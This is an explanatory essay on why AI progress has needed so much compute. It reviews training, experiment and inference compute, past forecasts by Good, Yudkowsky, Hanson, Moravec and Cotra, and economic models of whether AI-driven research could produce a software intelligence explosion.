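# Why AI progress has needed so much compute, and how far research responds to intelligence

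## How much compute AI progress took, and why that is a puzzle

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to predict text from very large collections of it. Specialised chips carry out the arithmetic this takes, and the amount of arithmetic is called compute. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Since 2012 developers have increased the compute used to train leading AI models by many orders of magnitude, while also improving the algorithms and data.

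The puzzle is why AI progress took such a large increase in compute. AI research is intellectual work done by very able people. If cleverer thinking speeds up research strongly, the field should have been able to advance a long way without more chips. Yet the best-known advances in language models each came with a large increase in compute. Researchers may have needed the chips to find or test their ideas, or the ideas may not have worked until the chips existed. Another possibility is that developers bought chips because chips were easier to obtain than good researchers.

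The answer bears on a current dispute over whether there could be a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating rate with no added hardware. AI systems have begun to do part of the research on AI, and some researchers expect such an explosion. Whether it could happen depends on how much additional thinking can achieve with the same chips. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe how human researchers, AI capabilities and experiments might combine to produce better algorithms. They add that the form of this relationship depends on "the returns to intelligence", meaning how much faster research goes when the researchers are cleverer and everything else stays fixed. They write that economists understand this quantity poorly.

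### The growth of training compute

OpenAI trained GPT-2, released in 2019, with about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. GPT-3 followed in 2020 with about 3 × 10²³, and GPT-4 in 2023 with about 2 × 10²⁵. Each model took roughly 70 times the compute of the one before it, so training compute grew by a factor of 5,000 in about four years.

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord reads these figures as a sign of weakness as well as of success. Each model was visibly better than the last, but people who put 70 times the resources into almost anything expect to see an improvement. If an approach needs exponentially growing inputs to make visible progress, we would normally conclude that it scales badly. Ord finds the same pattern in o1, a 2024 OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI's chart shows o1's accuracy in competition mathematics rising in a straight line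 on a logarithmic compute axis, which means that each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying compute again.

Ord also makes the argument more precise using scaling laws, which are statistical relationships between a model's error and the resources used to build it. A 2020 OpenAI paper measured error as test loss, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better, and found that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Halving the loss therefore requires multiplying compute by 2^(1/0.05), or 2²⁰, which is about a million.

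How discouraging this is depends on how useful a given fall in loss is. By the same law, a seventyfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only about 19 per cent, but GPT-3 used about seventy times as much compute as GPT-2 and wrote plainly better text. Ord accepts that practical and financial value may grow much faster than the technical measures. This helps explain why developers carried on, since a large company could still afford a run thousands of times larger than any before it, and the possible benefits were vast. Ord considers progress impressive per year but poor per unit of compute. He also points out that the human mind learns without an internet's worth of text, so methods that use resources far more efficiently may well exist, and researchers have had every incentive to look for them.

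The growth in compute began well before GPT-2. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, one of the largest models of 2020 used 600,000 times the compute of the 2012 model that first made deep learning popular. That is growth of a little over fivefold a year. CSET expected a slowdown soon, because training was expensive, chips were scarce and very large runs were hard to coordinate across many processors. It advised governments to invest in talented researchers rather than simply outspend rivals on compute.

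The slowdown did not happen. *Trends in AI* (2026), which the research group Epoch AI updated in November, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. Developers achieved this by running more chips in parallel, training for longer and buying better chips. The largest training run that Epoch AI had estimated by mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 25 times the figure for GPT-4.

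Not all of the most capable models have kept to this trend, however. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). That threshold is only five times the compute used to train GPT-4. Some of these models advanced the frontier of capability, and some took considerably less compute than the threshold. McCandlish credits much of the recent gain to better algorithms, but says compute remains an important foundation of AI research. His statement covers only "most" of the models, and Vladimir Nesov notes that it is consistent with larger runs for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most powerful models, in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

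The pattern was already visible a year earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 took less than three times its training compute. The fivefold trend follows the largest runs, which did not always produce the best models. Developers' total use of compute kept rising steeply, even though the puzzle might seem to have faded after 2023 if judged by released models alone. At OpenAI, where the estimates are most detailed, only a small part of the company's compute went into final training runs.

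### Three uses of compute

Training compute goes into the run that produces the model a developer releases. Experiment compute goes into trying out ideas in runs that do not produce the released model, from small tests of a new algorithm to rehearsals before a large run. Developers often call these rehearsals "derisking runs", as Epoch AI notes in its breakdown of OpenAI's spending. Inference compute goes into running a trained model, whether to answer a customer or to do research.

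Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. In 2025 the company split it roughly evenly between inference and research, including training. Anthropic's chips and data centres cost almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to a November entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

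Most spending on research compute goes to experiments and other preparatory work. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs made up 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. Their estimates for two much smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, are 12.3 and 22.6 per cent. Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because chips tend to stand idle more often during experiments due to failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs.

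Looking at only one of the three uses of compute can easily lead to the wrong conclusion. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. The company had learned to get more out of post-training, the further training a model receives after it has learned from general text, for instance in reasoning. Epoch AI illustrates this with rough figures. Suppose that GPT-4.5 took $200 million of pre-training (the first stage) and $2 million of post-training. With the new techniques, a model with only $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training could reach the same overall performance. In training, then, OpenAI had used better techniques in place of more compute. Yet its spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and the new techniques themselves required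 a great deal of testing.

When people say that progress needed compute, it therefore matters which kind they mean. If it needed training compute, good methods produce good models only in large runs. If it needed experiment compute, researchers cannot tell good methods from bad ones without many trials. An AI system that does research uses inference compute to think, so more inference compute means more research labour. The distinction between compute and thinking is thus less clear for such systems than for human researchers.

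Cunningham and colleagues model the three uses of compute separately. Experiments and inference both help improve algorithms, while training compute affects the capability of the resulting AI model. They found no public data on how much inference compute laboratories devote to research. The boundaries between these uses are also not always sharp. Epoch AI points out that if a large model writes the training text for a smaller one, it is unclear whether the large model's training compute should count towards the smaller one's.

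### Software progress and effective compute

Better algorithms and data also raise capability, and researchers need a common unit to compare their contribution with that of chips. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho defines software progress as a fall in the training compute needed to reach the same level of capability. The common unit is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from software progress.

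Suppose a developer needs 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP this year to reach a certain score on a test. A year later, with cleaner data and a better algorithm, it needs only 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the software gain is 3. The developer has also bought chips for a run of 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, four times the original. The effective compute of the new run is 3 × 3.6 × 10²⁵, or 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 12 times the original. The new model should be as good as one trained with the old software on that much real compute.

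The factors of 3 and 4 are annual rates that Ord quotes from Epoch AI. The factor of 4 for chips is 2 doublings a year and the factor of 3 for software is about 1.6, so software accounts for a little over 40 per cent of the growth. Other estimates differ widely. Ho's best guess for software progress is a factor of 10 a year, with a range from 2 to 50.

Effective compute is a convenient measure, but it assumes that a software gain is equally large at every scale. If a new algorithm helps a large training run more than a small one, part of what looks like software progress appears only because developers bought more chips. The measure also omits the compute used to discover software improvements, such as the experiments researchers ran to learn how to cut the requirement from 9 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

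### Candidate explanations

At least six explanations are worth considering, and several could be true at once. The most direct is that experiments take a lot of compute. Researchers often cannot work out by reasoning whether a change to a model will help, so they train models to find out. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas describes such experiments as essential before a company commits to a long and expensive training run. If this explanation is right, thinking and compute are complements, meaning that each is of little use without the other.

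Research also takes time because some experiments cannot be designed until others have finished. More chips let a laboratory run more tests at once, but they shorten a chain of dependent tests only if they make each test faster. Yet Epoch AI estimates that training time for frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It can be hard to tell whether time or compute is the constraint. For example, Epoch AI argues that OpenAI did not apply its new techniques to a model of GPT-4.5's size because this would have taken too much time or too much experiment compute.

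A method may also exist for years before anyone has the hardware that makes it worthwhile. Scale-dependent innovations are methods whose advantage grows with training compute. A researcher with a small computer could try one, see little benefit and reasonably drop it. Ho suggests that much of the measured software progress may come from scaling up a handful of these methods rather than from a steady flow of new ones.

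Or ideas may get harder to find. Researchers tend to make the easy improvements first. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from industries as different as agriculture and semiconductors that steady technological growth has required ever more research effort. The growing use of compute in AI could be one form of this increase in effort.

A more sceptical explanation is that developers used so much compute because it was cheap, even though something else might have served. Epoch AI estimates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 per cent more performance each year since 2023, whereas the supply of experienced researchers is harder to expand. If thinking and compute are substitutes, so that more of one can replace the other, developers would have relied on whichever was cheaper, and would have used a lot of compute that they could have done without. Falling chip prices cannot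 be the whole explanation, because the cost of training has itself risen by 3.5 times a year. For the explanation to hold, compute must have been cheap compared with the researchers whom the same money could have hired.

Finally, research may respond only weakly to intelligence. Smarter people would then get results only slightly faster even with plenty of chips and time, perhaps because discovery in this field depends more on persistence and luck than on insight. A shortage of compute for experiments could look the same, but in that case smarter people would get results faster as soon as they had enough chips.

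| Explanation | More compute, same researchers | More or cleverer researchers, same compute | What the record should contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly experiments | Research speeds up | Little gain, except from choosing experiments better | More improvements per researcher where experiment compute is plentiful |
| Serial dependence | Little gain, unless single runs finish sooner | Little gain from more people; some from people who need fewer steps | A pace set by how long experiments take and not by budgets |
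| Methods that pay only at scale | Gains once training runs grow | New ideas that bring little until runs grow | Long delays between a method's invention and its success |
| Ideas get harder to find | A gain that shrinks over time | A gain that shrinks over time | Research effort that must keep rising to hold the same pace |
| Compute was the cheap input | Research speeds up | Research also speeds up | Developers with few chips who make up for it with thought |
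| Weak response to intelligence | A gain is possible | More people may help; cleverer people barely do | Much abler researchers who do little better with equal compute and time |

The overall history of the field is a poor test of these predictions because the inputs grew together. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that total staff at frontier laboratories grew by 2 to 3 times a year between 2023 and 2025, while the number of AI chips grew by about 3.3 times a year. A good year for software followed increases in both staff and chips, so it is consistent with any of the six explanations. Cases where only one input changed are more informative, such as a laboratory that kept its staff but could not get more chips.

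## What was expected, and how the actual pace compared

Whether AI's use of compute is surprising depends on what one expected. Since the 1960s, forecasters have disagreed about how much machine intelligence would depend on ideas and how much on hardware, and several made predictions specific enough to check.

### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good was the first to argue that machine intelligence would build on itself, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better ones, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. According to SuperintelligenceRecord, a website that tracks such predictions, he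 also thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

Good's date was wrong, but his argument is harder to assess because he did not say how much better each generation of machines would be, or what its designers would need besides thought. If they have to build and test each candidate, the pace depends on that work as well as on their intelligence.

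The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later tried to supply the missing quantity. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) compares self-improvement to a nuclear reactor, where the outcome depends on how many further neutrons each neutron releases. If each improvement in an AI leads to less than one further improvement of the same size, progress dies out. If it leads to slightly more than one, growth is steady, like that of the world economy. If it leads to many more, there is an explosion.

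In his first case, which he calls the "intelligence fizzle", Yudkowsky assumes that each equal gain in performance requires multiplying the computing power. Toby Ord found much the same pattern in OpenAI's results. But in the fizzle, faster chips achieve so little that companies lose the incentive to build new chip factories. In reality, AI developers bought chips at a growing rate because each gain was worth more to them than it cost.

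### Yudkowsky's case for insight

Yudkowsky expected what he and the economist Robin Hanson called "foom", a very rapid rise in the intelligence of a single AI, over weeks or hours rather than years. They debated the question on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and in person in 2011, and Yudkowsky's institute published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, called Moore's Law, the regular doubling of computing power, a red herring in forecasts of AI. He asked how much Intel's chip research would slow down if its engineers had to use ten-year-old computers, and how much it would speed up if they had computers from ten years in the future. He guessed that a doubling might take nineteen months in the first case and seventeen in the second, instead of eighteen. At one doubling every eighteen months, computing power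 grows about a hundredfold in ten years, so his guess implies that a hundredfold change would alter the pace of research by about 6 per cent. The elasticity of research to compute (the percentage change in output when the input rises by one per cent) would then be only about 0.01.

Yudkowsky reasoned that Intel probably spent little on computing compared with salaries and factories, so computing power was unlikely to have limited its research. OpenAI's spending on research compute shows that AI research has turned out differently. Intel's engineers used computers as tools, whereas AI researchers experiment on programs that themselves use a lot of compute.

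He then supposed that the engineers were themselves programs, running on the chips they designed. Let *y* be the total thinking time they have experienced. If chip speed grows exponentially with *y*, thinking time accumulates at the rate d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*. The solution is *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*), which reaches infinity at a finite time *C*. The first doubling of chip speed takes eighteen months, the second nine, and the third four and a half.

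Yudkowsky did not consider this realistic, and he thought smarter minds would matter more than faster ones. His example also assumed that the engineers' instruments would speed up along with their thoughts. He noted that if sensors and manipulators were the limiting resource, progress would depend on how fast those improved. The same caveat applies to AI research, where the main instrument is the training run. Hanson objected that the model left out elements usually found in even the simplest growth models. He pointed out that two things can encourage each other's growth without that growth accelerating.

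Yudkowsky cites human evolution as evidence that insight matters more than hardware. Our brains are only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and he attributes most of the difference in ability to better algorithms. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. The mathematician John von Neumann was far more productive than an average person of his time, but his brain was not twice as large. Yudkowsky concludes that improvements in intelligence have not required exponential increases in computing power.

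This evidence is mostly about the compute needed to run a mind, and finding the design for one may take far more. Yudkowsky cites a rough estimate that natural selection went through 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ organisms before it produced humans. He thought it plausible that human engineers could design a mind with a tiny fraction of that search, since they are already better than evolution at making wheels and rockets. The main uncertainty about experiment compute is also how much trial and error a clever designer can avoid.

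*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of both men's predictions, quotes his rough estimate from the debate that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996. He thought the AI of the time was about ten important insights away from human level, possibly only one or two.

### Hanson's reply, and how both fared

Hanson expected progress to come from many accumulated inputs. He thought powerful new designs were rare and most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. In his view, AI had its successes when hardware became cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously". He wanted to forecast only with ideas, such as those of economics, that had already worked on familiar cases. Yudkowsky answered that past trends would not hold once the minds producing them changed. Moore's Law,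 for example, ought to speed up if AI systems took over the research behind it.

On compute, the reviewer judges Hanson right and Yudkowsky "quite wrong". Between 2012 and 2020, the compute used for machine learning runs doubled every six months, and this increase was nearly always central to the better results. Even a comparatively frugal company such as Keen Technologies has to buy a machine that would have been the world's most powerful supercomputer in 2008. Hanson did worse on other questions. He thought highly of Cyc, a database of hand-entered facts, and he thought digital copies of human brains were slightly more likely to arrive before AI than after it. Overall, the reviewer thinks Hanson's record is a little better than Yudkowsky's.

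Training compute has grown much faster than chips have become cheaper. Most of the growth came from larger budgets rather than the falling hardware costs that Hanson emphasised.

Yudkowsky replied in a later discussion, which *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes. He accepts that recent results have come from people using huge amounts of compute, but attributes this to "cognitive limitations of the researchers rather than a basic fact about computer science". Much cleverer researchers would, on this view, have needed less. The record of human research cannot refute this, since no such researchers took part in it. But he also gives up much of the original forecast, which was about what human programmers might soon achieve.

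Other readers of the review defended him by arguing that running old methods on a large scale was itself an intellectual achievement, and that researchers in 2008 could have built a small GPT model if someone had given them the recipe. The arithmetic partly supports this. The fastest supercomputer of 2008 performed about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at full speed it could have completed a training run of GPT-2's size, 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, in under seven weeks. No real run reaches full speed, but the hardware for GPT-2 more or less existed eleven years before the model did. GPT-3 would have taken the same machine more than nine years. Better ideas could therefore have made the first steps possible much earlier, but later ones would still have had to wait for more chips.

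Yudkowsky's own paper suggests a further defence. He argues that better brain algorithms made each additional neuron more useful, so our ancestors' brains grew instead of shrinking. Economists call it the Jevons paradox when using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it. AI developers who find better algorithms likewise have more reason to buy chips. Heavy use of compute is therefore compatible with algorithms being very important, but not with the claim that a small project could do without it.

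### Forecasts that started from hardware

Other forecasters started from how much computation a brain performs and asked when computers would match it. The best-known early example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1998 that matching the human brain would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second and that cheap machines would reach this speed in the 2020s. In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky rejected this kind of reasoning altogether.

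Moravec's date for the hardware was about right. A good graphics card now performs roughly as many operations a second as he estimated would be needed to run a mind. But he did not foresee how much computation it would take to train one. A machine of that speed would need more than 6,000 years to train GPT-4.

In her 2020 report "Bio Anchors", Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, asked how much compute it would take to train an AI with human-level abilities, and how quickly the effective compute available to developers was growing. She answered the first question with a weighted average of several guesses based on biology, including one based on the computation in a human brain and another on the computation in all animal brains over evolutionary history. Her central estimate was that such an AI would arrive in the 2050s.

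That now looks much too late to most people who follow the subject. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) traces the error mainly to software. Cotra's forecasts of compute spending and prices were close, but she expected algorithms to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, whereas Epoch AI's later estimate is 200 per cent, or a factor of three. With some smaller errors in the same direction, this led her to expect effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. If human-level AI requires a trillion times more effective compute than the starting point, reaching it would take about 22 years at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one.

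Cotra's main source for software progress was a study of image classifiers by Hernandez and Brown. They found that the compute needed to match the accuracy of a well-known 2012 model had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68 per cent a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate because researchers had no way to aim directly at human-level AI, as they can with a narrow test. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. Alexander adds that the measured rate varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Image classification was an easy task on which researchers had already made the obvious improvements.

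Yudkowsky underestimated how much hardware would contribute. Cotra started from hardware and underestimated software, which suggests that ideas contributed more than she allowed for. But her error does not show how much of the software progress came from better thinking, because some of the measured progress may depend on methods that work well only in large training runs.

People also disagree about whether her approach was sound. Alexander thinks it was, because progress has been smooth and measurable in effective compute, and correcting one or two numbers produces a forecast that still looks good. Yudkowsky had objected that nobody could know the anchors and that some new paradigm would throw off the calculation. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), a LessWrong post, argues that this is roughly what happened. Much of the recent acceleration came from letting models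 reason for longer before they answer. The post's example is GPT-5, which needed a far smaller increase in training compute than earlier generations had.

A commenter on that post defends Cotra, arguing that longer reasoning gave the field about two years of progress almost for free, but that it soon becomes more expensive than hiring people and so does not change the long-run trend. Even if that is right, Cotra's model forecast the growth of training compute and left out inference, an important use of compute that produced part of the later progress.

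### Cheaper capabilities, but no sooner

In early 2025 it was unclear whether fast software progress was speeding up progress at the frontier. In *Questions about the Future of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) observed that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 was falling tenfold each year. From the outside, these improvements seemed only to make existing capabilities cheaper, without bringing the next generation much sooner. He had assumed they would let developers train GPT-5 for what GPT-4 had cost.

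Patel noticed a large gap. With costs falling tenfold a year, GPT-4's budget should have been enough for the usual seventyfold step between generations after a little under two years, roughly the time between GPT-4's release and his article.

Patel suggested that developers might be running out of data, or that the engineering might become much harder as training runs grow. He also wondered whether an algorithmic improvement found at one scale gives the same compute savings multiple at another. If the multiple is smaller in larger runs, developers can use the improvement to reproduce an old model with little compute but still need far more to surpass it.

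Part of the puzzle has since been resolved, because better methods advanced the frontier in GPT-5 and some of Anthropic's 2026 models without a matching increase in training compute. But Patel was comparing training costs, which exclude both the search for those methods and the extra inference that longer reasoning takes.

### Slower than what?

AI progress has been slow and has taken enormous resources compared with Yudkowsky's desktop computer and handful of insights, but it has been faster than most forecasters expected in the past two years. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. He found that superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected too little.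 Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they predicted for the next six months typically took between six and 18 months.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
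| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

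The last forecast, from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, concerned unsolved problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, which its AI agents had found. That was 28 years before the survey's median date. Todd had given this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

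Todd attributes many of his errors to doubt about whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misjudged how test scores move. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score takes as long to rise from 2 to 4 per cent as from 10 to 20.

Not every forecast was too low. Todd's prediction of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. The surprises were what AI systems can do and how much customers pay for them.

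These forecasts also measure progress per year, and a field can beat all of them while using compute wastefully. Learning about compute requires a forecast that separates inputs from results, as Cotra's does. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within about two years, also separates them. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that measurable progress had moved at about 65 per cent of its pace, and by July they had raised the estimate to about 75 per cent. Growth in compute was mostly on schedule, with the possible exception of the largest single training run. The speed-up that AI gives to research on AI software was behind schedule, mainly because they now think it was smaller at the start than they had assumed.

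## Economic models: how far thinking can replace experiments

Economists have long modeled research as production, with people and equipment as inputs and discoveries as output, and calculated what happens when only one input grows. Most of the current debate about AI uses two short equations, which people on both sides accept as a starting point, though they disagree about the numbers to put in them.

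### Duplicated work and harder ideas

The first equation comes from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI, where it becomes:

progress = *R*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

*A* is the current efficiency of AI software, *R* is research effort, and progress is the amount by which *A* increases in a year.

The exponent λ (lambda) reflects how much research effort is wasted through duplication. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling progress takes four times the effort, because researchers try the same things or get in each other's way. Estimates from other fields suggest these losses are fairly large.

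The exponent β (beta) describes how past discoveries affect later ones. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, *R*^λ × *A*^(−β). If β is zero, a team of constant size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is positive, the team's percentage gains shrink as the software improves, so keeping up the same rate takes ever more effort. Economists describe this as ideas getting harder to find.

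Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, report this pattern everywhere they looked, across industries, products and firms. For example, each doubling of chip density under Moore's Law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

These figures give a rough value for β. In about forty years, density doubled some 20 times while research effort doubled a little over four times. If λ is 1, β is about 0.2, so each doubling of density raised the effort needed for the next one by about 15 per cent. Ideas got harder to find, but gradually enough that the industry still got nearly five doublings of density for each doubling of effort.

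Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) dispute that ideas are the problem. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, they find that firms now obtain more patents per unit of research input than they used to, but that the average firm's growth, controlling for its patents, has declined. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, however, since a minor improvement and a major invention can each earn one.

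The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research. It is roughly the number of times *A* doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and it determines whether AI could accelerate its own improvement. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that doubling the efficiency of their software lets the same chips supply twice as much research labour. *R* then grows in proportion to *A*, and the growth rate becomes proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Growth therefore speeds up if the returns are above 1 and slows down if they are below 1, a threshold like the one in Yudkowsky's nuclear reactor analogy.

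Cunningham and colleagues put the returns for AI software at about 1, almost exactly on the threshold. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort, and take both to be tripling each year. But their measure of research effort includes experiment compute, which had itself been tripling, whereas in a software intelligence explosion only the labour would grow.

### Adding compute to the model

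The second equation splits research effort into two inputs. Economists usually combine inputs with a formula called constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

effort = (0.5 × *K*^ρ + 0.5 × *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*K* is experiment compute and *L* is research labour. Both equal 1 today, and the weights of one half make them equally important at that point. The parameter ρ (rho) sets how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is 1, they are interchangeable. If ρ is 0, the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*, known as Cobb–Douglas. If ρ is negative, they are complements, and a shortage of either limits output.

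Suppose a laboratory gets ten times the research labour but no more chips, and ρ is −0.4, so 1/ρ is −2.5. Research then goes (0.5 × 10^(−0.4) + 0.5)^(−2.5), or about 2.4, times as fast. As labour grows further, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero and leaves only the compute term, so the pace can never exceed 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7, times today's.

The table repeats the calculation for other values. It shows the pace of research as a multiple of today's, with compute fixed and λ equal to 1.

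| Research labour | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10.4 | 31.6 |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 | 19.9 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling |

With ten times the labour, the three columns are close together. Nobody measures the pace of research precisely enough to tell 2.4 from 3.2, so even a large increase in hiring would reveal little about ρ. The columns differ greatly only when labour grows much further. Even at ρ = 0, where there is no ceiling, extra thinking brings modest gains. A laboratory needs a thousand times the labour to go about 32 times as fast, because compute still has half the weight in the model.

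### The estimate borrowed from manufacturing

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* bases its value of ρ on a 2014 estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval, who put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7. This means that if wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of machinery, manufacturers increase their machinery per worker by only 0.7 per cent. An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI concludes that if AI research is similar, an explosion driven by software alone would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

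Epoch AI does not show the calculation, but combining the two equations gives a similar answer. If λ and β are both 1, in line with returns of about 1, the growth rate is *R* divided by *A*. Unlimited labour raises *R* to 5.7, so software at first improves at 5.7 times today's rate. The rate falls as *A* rises, and returns to today's level once software is 5.7 times as efficient as it is now. At ρ = −0.2, it returns to that level after a 32-fold improvement.

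Epoch AI says it knows of no good estimate of ρ for AI research, but there is at least one for research in general. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, compared US patent applications between 1968 and 2019 with the labour and capital that went into research. They estimate an elasticity of 0.7 to 0.8, which means a ρ between about −0.43 and −0.25, and ceilings between 5 and 16 times today's pace if the inputs start out equally important. They also reject the view that ideas are getting harder to find, and conclude that the capital needed to find them has become scarce. If that is right, some of what looks like a high β is a shortage of equipment. However, the study covers all kinds of research, and a wind tunnel or a chemistry laboratory may be harder to replace with thought than a graphics card.

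The economists Jones and Tonetti reach a similar conclusion about automation in general. In their model of the US economy, tasks are poor substitutes for each other, so output depends on the "weak links", the tasks that machines have not yet taken over. Automation makes growth accelerate, but remarkably slowly, even when machines do most of the tasks.

More direct evidence also comes from AI, though it is weak. Epoch AI points out that, of the software fields it has studied, AI has had the fastest software progress and the fastest growth in experiment compute, each at 3- to 4-fold a year. Tamay Besiroglu, who used to work at Epoch AI, said in a 2025 interview with Patel that traditional software improved by about 30 per cent a year, roughly in line with hardware. AI progressed at a similar rate, he said, until the deep-learning era, when software progress and compute growth sped up together.

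Patel was not convinced that one caused the other. He pointed out that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with far less compute, through a clearer vision and more concentrated effort. Ege Erdil, another participant, replied that this is what one should expect if the two inputs are complements. Either can be the bottleneck, so a laboratory with plenty of chips and poor judgement will fall behind. Erdil's logic is right, but it also means that we cannot determine the value of ρ from stories of small teams beating large ones.

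Epoch AI also argues that companies had already automated much of the programming in research, yet research had not sped up dramatically. That was before coding agents were widely used, and Cunningham and colleagues now see signs that AI is speeding up AI research.

### Davidson's replies

The most detailed reply to this argument is *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson of Forethought. Davidson accepts that compute may eventually limit progress, but thinks that ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. The economic estimates he had heard of range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap progress at about 2 to 100 times today's pace, so nearly all of them are more pessimistic than his own.

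He first questions how far anyone can extrapolate these estimates. Studies of ρ typically observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by about a factor of two, whereas a software intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Economists use the CES formula mainly because it is mathematically convenient, and nobody has tested it over such a range. This is a good reason to distrust the figure of 5.7, but the true ceiling could also be lower. Besiroglu, who argues the opposite side, made much the same criticism of the data. He told Patel that companies rarely expand one input far ahead of the others because doing so is wasteful, so the cases that would reveal ρ almost never occur.

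Davidson also argues that people adapt. Estimates of ρ over longer periods tend to be closer to zero, and in 2003 Charles Jones suggested why. Extra workers add little at first in a factory with a fixed number of machines, but eventually someone invents a way of working that needs fewer machines per worker. Davidson expects AI researchers that think very fast to reorganise their work within days or weeks.

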